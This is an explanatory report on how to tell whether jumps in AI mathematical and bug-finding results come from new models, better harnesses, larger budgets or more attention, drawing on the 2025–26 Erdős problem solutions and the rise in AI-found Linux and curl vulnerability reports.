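# Did the new model do it? Attributing jumps in AI capability when models, tools and attention change together

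## The question and the case used to explain it

Attributing a jump in AI capability means working out which of several changes produced it. If a system solves a problem it failed on last year, it may contain a better model, but its users may also have built better software around the model, paid for more computing time, or tried more often. These changes tend to happen together.

A well-documented case comes from the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. In mid-January, Signpost News (2026) reported that since Christmas at least 15 questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had moved from "open" to "solved" on the website that tracks them, and that 11 of those entries credited AI. The count probably came from TechCrunch, a technology news site, which Storyboard18 credits for its account of the same events.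 Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports 111 such moves over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or between five and six a month. Fifteen in three weeks is close to four times that pace.

Signpost News tied the surge to GPT-5.2 and its "markedly improved mathematical reasoning". OpenAI had advertised two versions, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, as its "strongest models yet for scientific and mathematical work". The explanation is plausible, but it is only one candidate because much else changed in the same months.

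### Erdős problems and Lean proofs

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often offering prizes from $10 to several thousand dollars. Most are in number theory, the study of whole numbers, or in combinatorics and graph theory, which deal with counting, arrangements and networks. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, at first for his own use. By the second half of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

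The problems vary enormously in difficulty. Specialists have tried and failed to solve some of them for decades, while others sat in obscure papers where few people ever looked at them. Erdős left some questions ambiguous, so Bloom had to choose the most sensible version. The label "open" means only, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and failed to find one.

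Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as stated is true, barring a fault in the checking software. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's set of 68 hard Erdős problems in Lean, relies on three things to check proofs correctly: the kernel, the program that compares a submission with the official statement, and the sealed environment in which that program runs.

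A Lean proof can settle a problem "as stated" without answering the question Erdős meant to ask. Problem 123 takes three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, each at least 1 and no two sharing a factor greater than 1, and asks whether every large integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form *aᵏbˡcᵐ*, none of which divides another. If all three equal 1, the only number of that form is 1, so the answer is trivially no. Lean would accept that as a disproof, so Snyder, a developer who says his system has proved the result in Lean, required all three numbers to exceed 1. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database of AI attempts, has a review label, "technicality", for answers that meet the wording of a problem but miss its intent. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so it would accept a formal proof of something Erdős settled himself fifty years ago.

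### From October 2025 to autumn 2026

The first headline claim, that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, was wrong. The model had found solutions that people had already published. In the autumn of 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem and got back a reference to an existing solution. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In October Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He later deleted the post, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes it.

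That was still useful work, and it continued. Scientific American reported that by February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, most of them through this kind of literature search. So AI can help change a problem's status without having solved the problem itself.

In December, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before leaving college, began giving batches of problems to the newest models. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which the pair believed was the first fully autonomous solution by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper.

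By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The mathematician Terence Tao, probably the best-known participant on Bloom's site, judged that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", but noted that the solution followed feedback on a first attempt and that people had found similar results with similar proofs. About a week later, *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* (Harvey, 2026) described how the software engineer Neel Somani obtained a proof for Problem 397 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Somani also prompted the January solution to Problem 281. According to The Decoder, Tao called this one "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, while warning that failures seldom get published. Earlier proofs may have influenced the answer, but he found the argument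 "rather different" from them.

Large companies began working on the problems at about the same time. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run its Gemini model on 700 problems labelled "open", finding four new solutions and nine old ones that had been forgotten. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its agent, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved 9 of 353 problems. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that, despite the corporate interest, most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available chatbots. One of the better results was on Problem 1196, which concerns collections of integers in which no number divides any other. Price and Barreto published it in May with Tao and several other professional mathematicians.

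On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly 1 apart among *n* points in the plane grows no faster than *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The new construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many *n*, with a fixed δ above zero, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ = 0.014 works. This was a different sort of success from the January ones, because the question was famous and central to its field, and generations of specialists had worked on it.

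On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. They settled Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183, among others. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, after giving it roughly 4,000 problems from most areas of mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the groups and noted that three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's tally, 17 of its 68 problems had been solved since August, many of them in the October release. Outsiders still cannot run the model. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland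 advised that, until they can, the claim that a single agent solved such problems in one go should be treated as unverified.

### What else changed, and the words for it

A *model* is one fixed version of a trained network, without the software around it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are therefore different models. ChatGPT is a product that runs a model, and a name like "GPT-5.2 Pro" refers to both a network and the settings OpenAI runs it under. Newspapers rarely distinguish between the network, its settings and the product when they report on the Erdős results.

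A *harness* (many sources write "scaffold") is the software that runs a model on a task, made up of the instructions, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. Price did the harness's job by hand, asking a chatbot for a solution, giving the answer to a fresh copy to check, and repeating this until an answer held up. Snyder's program automates the process on a larger scale, running up to 20 GPT-5.6 agents at once, each on its own server with Lean, algebra software and a searchable library of theorems. By Snyder's own count, it lists 27 proposed solutions to Erdős problems.

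Proof-checking tools also improved over this period. For Problem 728, Barreto used Aristotle, a separate tool made by the startup Harmonic, to certify the argument's logic. By August, OpenAI's model was writing the Lean proofs for its own results.

*Budget* means the tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes), money, time and number of tries allowed on one task. *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that the work on Problem 397 took less than 15 minutes. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. Budgets can be far larger. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI told reporters it had spent millions of dollars of computing on the Millennium Prize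 Problems, a short list of famous questions that carry million-dollar prizes, after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. A company can measure how much the budget matters for one problem. After checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI ran its models on the same problem again with varying amounts of computing and published the success rates.

*Elicitation* means getting the best performance out of a fixed model through the prompt, the harness and the budget. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they mentioned that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present each problem as easier than it was, which Barreto called "gaslighting". thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes part of OpenAI's October prompt, which was blunter about open problems: "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution".

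*Attention* covers how many people try a model on a kind of problem, how skilled they are and how hard they try. It had been rising since before GPT-5.2 existed. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone but then started playing with them. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment function to his site, and a community formed around it. Activity "skyrocketed" after the October literature searches, according to Scientific American.

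Some of that activity involved no AI. In November Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress he had made unaided on Problem 1102, and Tao checked his argument the same day. Four of the 15 problems in the January count carried no explicit credit to AI. The general press covered the story widely over the winter, and Semafor included *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) in a daily news briefing in February. By August OpenAI was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models.

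*Contamination* is the presence of a solution, or much of it, in the model's training data or in the literature it can search. Erdős's own resolution of Problem 333 had been in print since 1977, so a correct proof from a chatbot could be new reasoning or partly recalled text, and we can't tell which from the proof alone. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* describes the systems as mostly rehashing techniques from the existing literature, including in some of Price and Barreto's earlier solutions. Mathematicians ordinarily reuse known techniques, but reusing a nearly identical argument from a neighbouring problem is closer to contamination. Problem 728 is a borderline case because similar results had been proved by similar methods.

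### Who needs the answer

"The system improved" is true if the model or the harness got better, or if somebody raised the budget. If only attention increased, the claim is false, because more patient users tried the same system on more problems. People who have to act on the news need to know which of these happened.

A forecaster who extends the winter's pace into the following year is assuming that whatever caused it will continue. Companies can keep training new models, but the neglected problems that a careful search can solve will run out. Evaluators usually test a model for dangerous or valuable abilities in their own harness and on a limited budget. If much of the performance comes from what users build later, these tests will underestimate it, and evaluators would like to know by how much.

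A company that already pays for last year's model can either buy the new one or pay an engineer to build a checking loop like Price's around the old one. Regulators face a similar choice when they decide where a legal duty should apply. A single safety test before release makes sense if the model already has its full ability by then, but if a good part of that ability comes months later, from better harnesses and bigger budgets, the test has to be repeated even though the model hasn't changed.

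## Why a cluster after a release does not show its cause

Outsiders seldom see an AI system's failed attempts on an open problem. They see the attempts that worked and that somebody then announced. The number of successes the public hears about in a month is therefore a product of three quantities:

*reported successes = attempts × chance of success × chance of a report*

An attempt is one try at one problem. Its chance of success depends on the model, the harness and the budget. Attention mostly raises the number of attempts, although skilled users also get more out of each one. The chance of a report depends on whether the user recognises a correct answer, checks it and tells someone.

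### Three ways to get from one to ten

Suppose people make 100 attempts a month, 2% succeed, and users report half of the successes. The public hears of one success a month. Later, it hears of ten a month. Each of the three scenarios below could produce that increase.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Chance of a report | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1 |
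| World A | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| World B | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| World C | 250 | 5% | 80% | 10 |

In world A each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed. In world B people make ten times as many attempts, and each is as likely to succeed as before. In world C all three factors have changed, none by more than 2.5 times. Someone who reads only the announcements can't tell these worlds apart. Counting the failures would distinguish them, since there are 80 a month in world A and 980 in world B, but few people publish their failures.

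For world C one can at least say how much each factor contributed. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add up:

ln 10 = ln 2.5 + ln 2.5 + ln 1.6, or 2.30 ≈ 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.47

Attempts therefore account for about 40% of the growth, the chance of success for another 40%, and reporting for 20%. These shares don't show what caused the growth. The 40% from the chance of success might be due entirely to a new model, or entirely to a better harness around the old one.

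The Erdős count rose about fourfold in the winter of 2025–26. If all three factors grew equally, each needed to grow by only about 59%, which would not have looked dramatic to the people involved.

The fourfold figure also depends on the months chosen for comparison. The older pace of five or six solutions a month is from a period that ended in August 2025, before the literature searches began. Between October and February, AI tools helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved, or roughly 25 a month. In the January tally, 11 solutions were credited to AI, or about 16 a month, so the weeks after GPT-5.2 were not especially fast compared with the autumn. The two tallies may follow different rules, so the gap between 16 and 25 means little. Most of the 100 were marked as solved because somebody had found the solution in an old paper, whereas several of the January solutions were new proofs.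 Only the new proofs might be evidence about GPT-5.2, and there were considerably fewer of them than the headline number.

The four January solutions that did not credit AI came in three weeks, or about six a month, which is almost exactly the old pace for all solutions. If the site had merely become busier, the number of unaided solutions should have risen too, so this is mild evidence that something specific to AI had changed. But four solutions are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from under two to about 15 a month, and some of those solvers may have used AI without mentioning it.

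### What more data could not settle

More of the same data would not distinguish the three worlds. Someone could count ten reported successes a month for ten years and know the product of the three factors exactly, but still not know any of the factors. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*. An effect is unidentified if explanations that disagree about it predict exactly the same data, because then no amount of that data can determine the effect.

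The same thing can happen within the chance of success. Imagine that every new model arrives with a new harness and that all users switch to both on the same day. Let *M* be 0 before the switch and 1 after it, and let *H* do the same for the harness. A simple description of the results is

log(chance of success) = *a* + *mM* + *hH*

where *m* is the contribution of the model and *h* that of the harness. Since *M* and *H* are always equal, the data only ever show the sum *m* + *h*. If the sum is 2, the model may have contributed all of it, or the harness may have. The model may even have contributed 3 and the harness −1, which would mean that the new software was holding the new model back. The textbook name for this is perfect collinearity, or perfect overlap of causes. To break it, somebody has to run the old model in the new harness or the new model in the old one.

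Barreto and Price's work is an example of this overlap, since they started using GPT-5.2 and worked out their "gaslighting" prompts at about the same time. They found that the prompts helped, but this was an informal comparison with the model held fixed. It can't show whether an older model would have done as well with the same prompts.

The overlap is seldom perfect, because some users keep their old software for a while and others change it between releases. The effects can then be separated in principle, but doing so can take many more observations. In an ordinary regression with two causes, overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the causes. To reach the same precision, an analyst needs about five times as many observations at a correlation of 0.9 than with uncorrelated causes, and about fifty times as many at 0.99. The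 January count contained 11 solutions credited to AI.

### Attention can be a confounder or a mediator

A *confounder* is something that changes along with the suspected cause and also affects the outcome. Interest in AI and mathematics had been growing since the summer of 2025 and would have brought more attempts in January even if OpenAI had released nothing. The Christmas holidays may have been another confounder, since they began soon after the release and some of the people involved were students. An analyst who ignores confounders will credit GPT-5.2 with their effects.

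A *mediator* is something that a cause changes and through which it has part of its effect. After OpenAI announced its strongest model yet for mathematical work, some people will have tried it on an Erdős problem because of the announcement. Their attempts would not have happened without the release, so they are part of its effect, even though they are not evidence of how good the model is.

World C shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose that the release caused everything in it, so that the better model raised the chance of success from 2% to 5%, the publicity brought 150 extra attempts, and the excitement made users readier to report. The total effect of the release is nine extra reported successes a month. The model effect is the change from 2% to 5%, with harness, budget and attention held fixed. With attempts and reporting at their old levels, that alone would have produced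 100 × 5% × 50% = 2.5 reports a month, an increase of 1.5. Nine and 1.5 are both correct, and they answer different questions. (At the new levels of attempts and reporting, the same improvement would have been worth six reports rather than 1.5, because the factors multiply.)

The analyst therefore has to choose which effect to measure before choosing a method. Bloom needs the total effect to estimate how many claimed proofs will arrive after the next launch. An evaluator who wants to know what the new network can do needs the model effect. Dividing successes by attempts suits the evaluator because it removes the influence of the extra attempts, but Bloom's estimate has to include that influence.

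Dividing successes by attempts isn't enough to isolate the effect of a new model, because the users and the problems they choose can change too. New models may attract the most skilled users first. The success rate per attempt would then rise partly because better mathematicians are writing the prompts, and comparing users who made equal numbers of attempts wouldn't remove the difference in skill. If newcomers start with the easiest open problems, the average chance of success also rises, even if the system hasn't changed.

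Success also attracts attention, as it did after the October literature searches. A solution announced one day may prompt other people to make their own attempts the next day. Suppose each reported success prompts enough new attempts to produce, on average, another 0.8 reported successes. One initial success then leads to five in all, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. If the average is 0.5 instead, the total is two. A small change in how eagerly people copy each other could therefore determine whether one success grows into a cluster or stays isolated.

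### Most days fall soon after a release

Timing would be better evidence if releases were rare. A working list of major model releases by the leading AI companies gives 11 December 2025, then 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 June, 9 July, 24 July, 1 September and 3 September 2026. These dates span 266 days, of which 195 (73%) are either a release day or one of the 29 days after a release.

Nearly three-quarters of the days in those months fell "soon after a new model". Three clusters that had nothing to do with any release would therefore all fall on such days about 39% of the time. The exact list of releases makes little difference, because removing any one of the nine dates leaves at least 62% of the days covered, and adding releases from smaller companies would raise the share.

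Suppose that any cluster caused by a release occurs within 30 days of it. The observed timing then has a probability of 100% if a release caused the cluster and 73% if it didn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a release was the cause should raise that only to about 58%.

A narrower window makes a coincidence stronger evidence, because only 19% of the days fall in the week that starts with a release. A cluster in that week would raise the same person's estimate from 50% to about 84%. The winter cluster does not meet this stricter test, because the solution to Problem 728 came by 4 January, 24 days after GPT-5.2. This delay is only weak evidence against the model, since users need time to learn what a new system can do and to check its proofs. But an analyst who allows for such delays has to use a wide window, which makes the evidence weak, and choosing the window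 after seeing the dates would weaken it further.

Two of the year's best-known results fell inside these windows by coincidence. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came 27 days after the release of 23 April, and the ten results of 1 August came eight days after the release of 24 July. Models that OpenAI had not released at the time produced both, so anyone going by dates alone would have credited the wrong model each time.

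### Steady progress can look like a jump

Even if a better model did cause the cluster, the model need not have improved suddenly. A common way to describe the chance of success is the logistic function,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

where *a* is the ability of the system and *d* is the difficulty of the problem, on the same scale. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Far below that point it is tiny, and each extra unit of ability multiplies it by nearly e, or about 2.7.

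In a hypothetical example, the current system tries each of 300 equally difficult problems once a quarter. Its ability starts six units below their difficulty and rises by one unit every quarter. Over five quarters, the chance of solving each problem goes from 0.25% to 0.67%, 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9%, so the expected number of solutions goes from about 0.7 to 2, 5, 14 and 36.

There are almost no solutions in the first half-year. A handful then appear, which might be luck, and then 14 appear in one quarter and journalists start counting. Whichever model came out that quarter will look like the breakthrough, although it added exactly as much ability as each model before it. The next quarter brings 36 solutions, and the one after that would bring roughly 81.

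If someone had recorded all 300 attempts each quarter, the steady improvement would be visible. The logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), runs −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, which is a straight line. A real jump in ability would put a kink in it. Nobody can draw that line from announced successes alone, because they are what Epoch AI called "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch adds that companies and users have not systematically compared models on the same problems, so we don't know when models first became able to prove the results they are now famous for.

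The example exaggerates in one respect, since real problems are not equally hard. If their difficulty were spread evenly over a wide range, each equal gain in ability would yield about the same number of new solutions, and the count would rise in a straight line. Bloom's list probably lies somewhere between these two cases, because it has a large group of obscure questions and a smaller group of harder ones. Once systems became able to solve the obscure questions, many could be solved within a few months. The pace would then slow until systems could solve the harder ones.

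The curve is also not evidence that the ability came from the model, because a harness that catches more errors or a budget that allows longer reasoning would move a system along it in the same way.

### Was GPT-5.2 ahead of the trend?

Tests unrelated to the Erdős problems offer one way to look for a real jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve, much like the one above, that predicts a model's score from its index value. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between index values are meaningful, and a 10-point rise is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

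In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, so a model on that trend would have scored about 155. Only a score clearly above that would support the claim that GPT-5.2 was a leap in general ability. The longer record gives little reason to expect one. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 after about 13 months, or roughly 16 points a year. That average could still include a burst of progress in December, but only if slower months followed.

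A model on trend can still be much better than its predecessor. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Four months of ordinary progress therefore amounted to about one doubling. On a steep enough part of a logistic curve, that could be the difference between solving an occasional problem and solving a cluster of them.

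The index is a more limited guide to mathematics. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model that does well in general usually does well at mathematics too, but there are plenty of exceptions.

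The correlations probably make the index look more reliable for this purpose than it is. Benchmarks that cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will rank them in much the same order, because the newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch points out that benchmarks covering a narrow range of dates may disagree more, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were released only four months apart.

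Epoch also calculates a separate index for mathematics. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall performs on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. This index would be a better test of OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 was especially strong in mathematical work, because a specialised model can have a modest general score. Still, most mathematics benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, and finding a new proof is a different task. When Epoch gave five AIs its 68 Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, the best scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Scores that close to zero are on the flat part of the curve, where models of different ability get nearly the same score.

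Problems with the underlying scores also affect the index. Some scores come from developers' own reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks. It runs its own tests and collects independent results to reduce this problem. Developers also choose the harness and budget for the tests they report, so a higher value may not come from the network alone. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly shift the values of old models. A difference of a point or two between GPT-5.2 and the trend would not mean much.

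### A similar surge in bug reports

Maintainers of free software saw their own surge over the same winter and spring. Late in 2025, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, noticed a marked rise in commits, the individual changes to the code. According to *Open Source Makes Bugs Shallow Linus Torvalds Says AI Makes Them Public*, Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, at first assumed that contributors wanted to get their work into version 7.0. By May 2026 he instead attributed the rise to AI tools that had become "good enough for a lot of people". His first explanation had also involved a release, in this case of the kernel, and it had fitted the timing well.

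Security fixes rose as well. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that developers fixed around 500 CVEs, or publicly numbered security flaws, per version through much of the 6.x series, over 1,000 in version 7.0 and over 1,500 in 7.2. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions, published the chart of these counts in August. A Russian report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), describes him hinting that certain tools had lately become a little better at finding bugs. He also confirmed that the chart counts flaws fixed in each version, whatever their age. Its rise therefore shows how much harder or better people were searching, and is little evidence of whether new code had become worse.

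Crediting "better tools" does not separate the effects of the model, the harness and the money. In a social media discussion in March, hanno (2026), who has long followed software vulnerabilities, described being unimpressed by early AI results on the Firefox browser, because anyone with unlimited funds and a team of top experts could find plenty of bugs there. In this report's terms, hanno suspected that budget and attention were the cause. Good reports then began appearing everywhere, and hanno was running out of reasons to doubt that the tools had become very good. Kroah-Hartman replied that the change was real. Another participant wondered whether nobody had previously bothered to pay for such searches, and whether they would continue if users had to bear the true cost of the models. The spread of the reports is evidence against a single well-funded project as the explanation, but not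 against cheap, subsidised access, which would also have reached everyone.

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In April its maintainer reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that security reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Between 15% and 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. In late May Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. If the share held, confirmed vulnerabilities had increased by the same factor since 2024, entirely because there were more reports. As with the Erdős count, the explanation depends on the baseline. Compared with 2025, when junk reports had flooded the project, both the number of reports and their quality had risen.

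Stenberg's project had also changed how it handled bug reports during this period. It stopped paying for them on 1 February because of the junk, and in March it returned to HackerOne, a platform for such reports, after trying GitHub. He writes that the nature of the reports changed "from that day". In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg dates the shift more loosely, to "maybe at some point in March 2026". Ending the payments removed a reason to send junk, which would raise the share of good reports even if AI had not improved. Reporters rarely say which model they used, so matching the change to a model release is hardly possible.

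When Stenberg asked other projects, people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, git, Python and more than twenty others told him they were seeing the same trend. Local explanations, such as a project ending payments for bugs in February or preparing Linux 7.0, therefore can't account for most of the rise. Causes common to all the projects remain possible, including better models, better harnesses, lower prices and word of mouth. The reported start dates differ somewhat. A developer of systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, placed the improvement in late 2025, several months before curl's. People gradually adopting the tools would explain that difference better than a single release would, although these are recollections and not measurements.

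The kernel's duplicate reports show a weakness in the simple formula. Torvalds complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message quoted by TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*. If ten people find the same bug, they have made ten successful attempts but found only one bug to fix. Suppose a tool can find 100 bugs and each attempt turns up one of them at random. A hundred attempts will find about 63 different bugs, and a thousand will find practically all 100, so ten times as many attempts produce only about 1.6 times as many distinct discoveries. The same is true of open problems, because only the first solution changes a problem's label. World B, with its thousand attempts, can keep producing ten new solutions a month only while there are enough unsolved problems within the system's reach.

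A few reports give both attempts and successes. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* describes a run by an unnamed person that searched 200 targets in three days, using 11 sessions at a time and $10,000 worth of tokens. It produced 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 each. We can estimate a yield and a price from these figures, but without the model's name or a second run with an older model, we can't tell whether the same money would have bought the same findings a year earlier.

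A rule change can alter the chance that a bug is reported. In December, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) described new kernel rules that send AI-found bugs through the public process with no embargo, the period of secrecy in which developers prepare a fix. If a project had kept each such bug secret for a month and then stopped, the next month's public count would include both the waiting bugs and the new ones, so it would double for that month even if no one had released a model.

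## Counting the failures as well as the successes

To work out the chance of success, an analyst needs a record of every attempt, including the failures. For each attempt, the record should give the problem, the exact model version, the harness, the prompt, the budget, any human help, the dates of the attempt and the announcement, the outcome and the prior literature. A typical announcement gives only the problem, the product name and the fact that the attempt succeeded.

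In August 2026, Terence Tao published *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Tao (2026) writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template, with blanks for the tools, expense, supervision, tasks, fields, success rate and level of quality. People who disagree about the claim may have filled in the blanks differently.

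Tao argues that most of the public evidence did not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out how many attempts they made, how much they guided the model, how much computing they used and how much of the answer was already in the literature. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he also called current tools "very opaque about their process". So a user who keeps no notes may be unable to reconstruct these details later.

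### What goes wrong when a field is missing

A price means little without the number of attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that the tokens needed to find its ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean under $2,000 for each problem, but it could also mean $2,000 for all ten, or $200 each. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on and failed to solve. At $2,000 per attempt, a laboratory that solves one problem in five pays $10,000 per solution, and one that solves one in fifty pays $100,000. The quoted figure also covers only the search for solutions, not people's later use of the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

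A record that omits human help and the harness gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Erdős Problem 728 is usually described as a success for GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes a longer process, in which the model proved a tightened version of the problem and Aristotle translated the proof into Lean, repairing some minor errors. Community members then used several other AI tools to turn the formal proof into readable text, fill its gaps and connect it to earlier research.

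The amount of human help also varies with the choice of problem. Tao noticed that the more of the work AI had done, the simpler the solution tended to be. He attributed this partly to selection, because anyone can run an autonomous system over hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward answers, while people working with a model tend to choose harder ones. An analyst who compared autonomous and assisted solutions without recording difficulty would misjudge how much the human help contributed.

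Prior literature is the hardest field to fill in. Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and most of its caveats concern this field and the difficulty of the problems. Many of the easier problems have never been studied seriously, so one may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody tried hard to solve it. Tao also cautions that a solution that seems new may already be in print, and that nobody should infer a success rate from the wiki's list.

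Later discoveries have made several of the winter's results look less original. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Problem 397, which Somani and GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also lists Problem 281, which Tao had called perhaps the most unambiguous success, among those whose solutions proved redundant with the literature, although the paper's table still counts it as an autonomous solution. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for Problem 205 resembles a heuristic that Wouter van Doorn had posted in the problem's discussion on Bloom's site.

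Relevant earlier work can be overlooked even on famous problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. An entry for prior literature should therefore give the date of the last search, because "none found" may no longer be true a month later.

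### Two attempts to supply a denominator

The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database that logs failed attempts as well as successful ones. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that the database showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated among easier problems.

That rate depends on what counts as a success. On the database's website, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have a solution. A separate label records the community's verdict, using one of nine options, including "unreviewed", "trivial", "known" and "accepted". Many entries may never get a firm verdict, since expert time is scarce. Tao describes dozens of AI-generated proofs on Bloom's site, many of which no expert has yet vouched for, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to judge. If an analyst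 counts unreviewed proofs as failures, the newest model will look worse than it is, because reviewers have had the least time to check its work.

The database is also a poor basis for comparing models. GPT-5.2 Pro made most of the attempts, and the site accepts contributions only from the most advanced systems. Although that rule keeps out junk, it also excludes the older models whose failures would show what the new one added. Because contributors choose what to upload, nobody knows how many attempts are missing.

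A sweep avoids that last difficulty because it runs one system on every problem in a list fixed in advance. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a harness that Google DeepMind had built around its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then marked "open" on Bloom's site. Aletheia includes a checker that reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and rejects those that look wrong. Mathematicians then graded the remaining proofs, and on Tao's advice the team published the count at each stage.

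| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems put to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Answers the checker passed as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and settling the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

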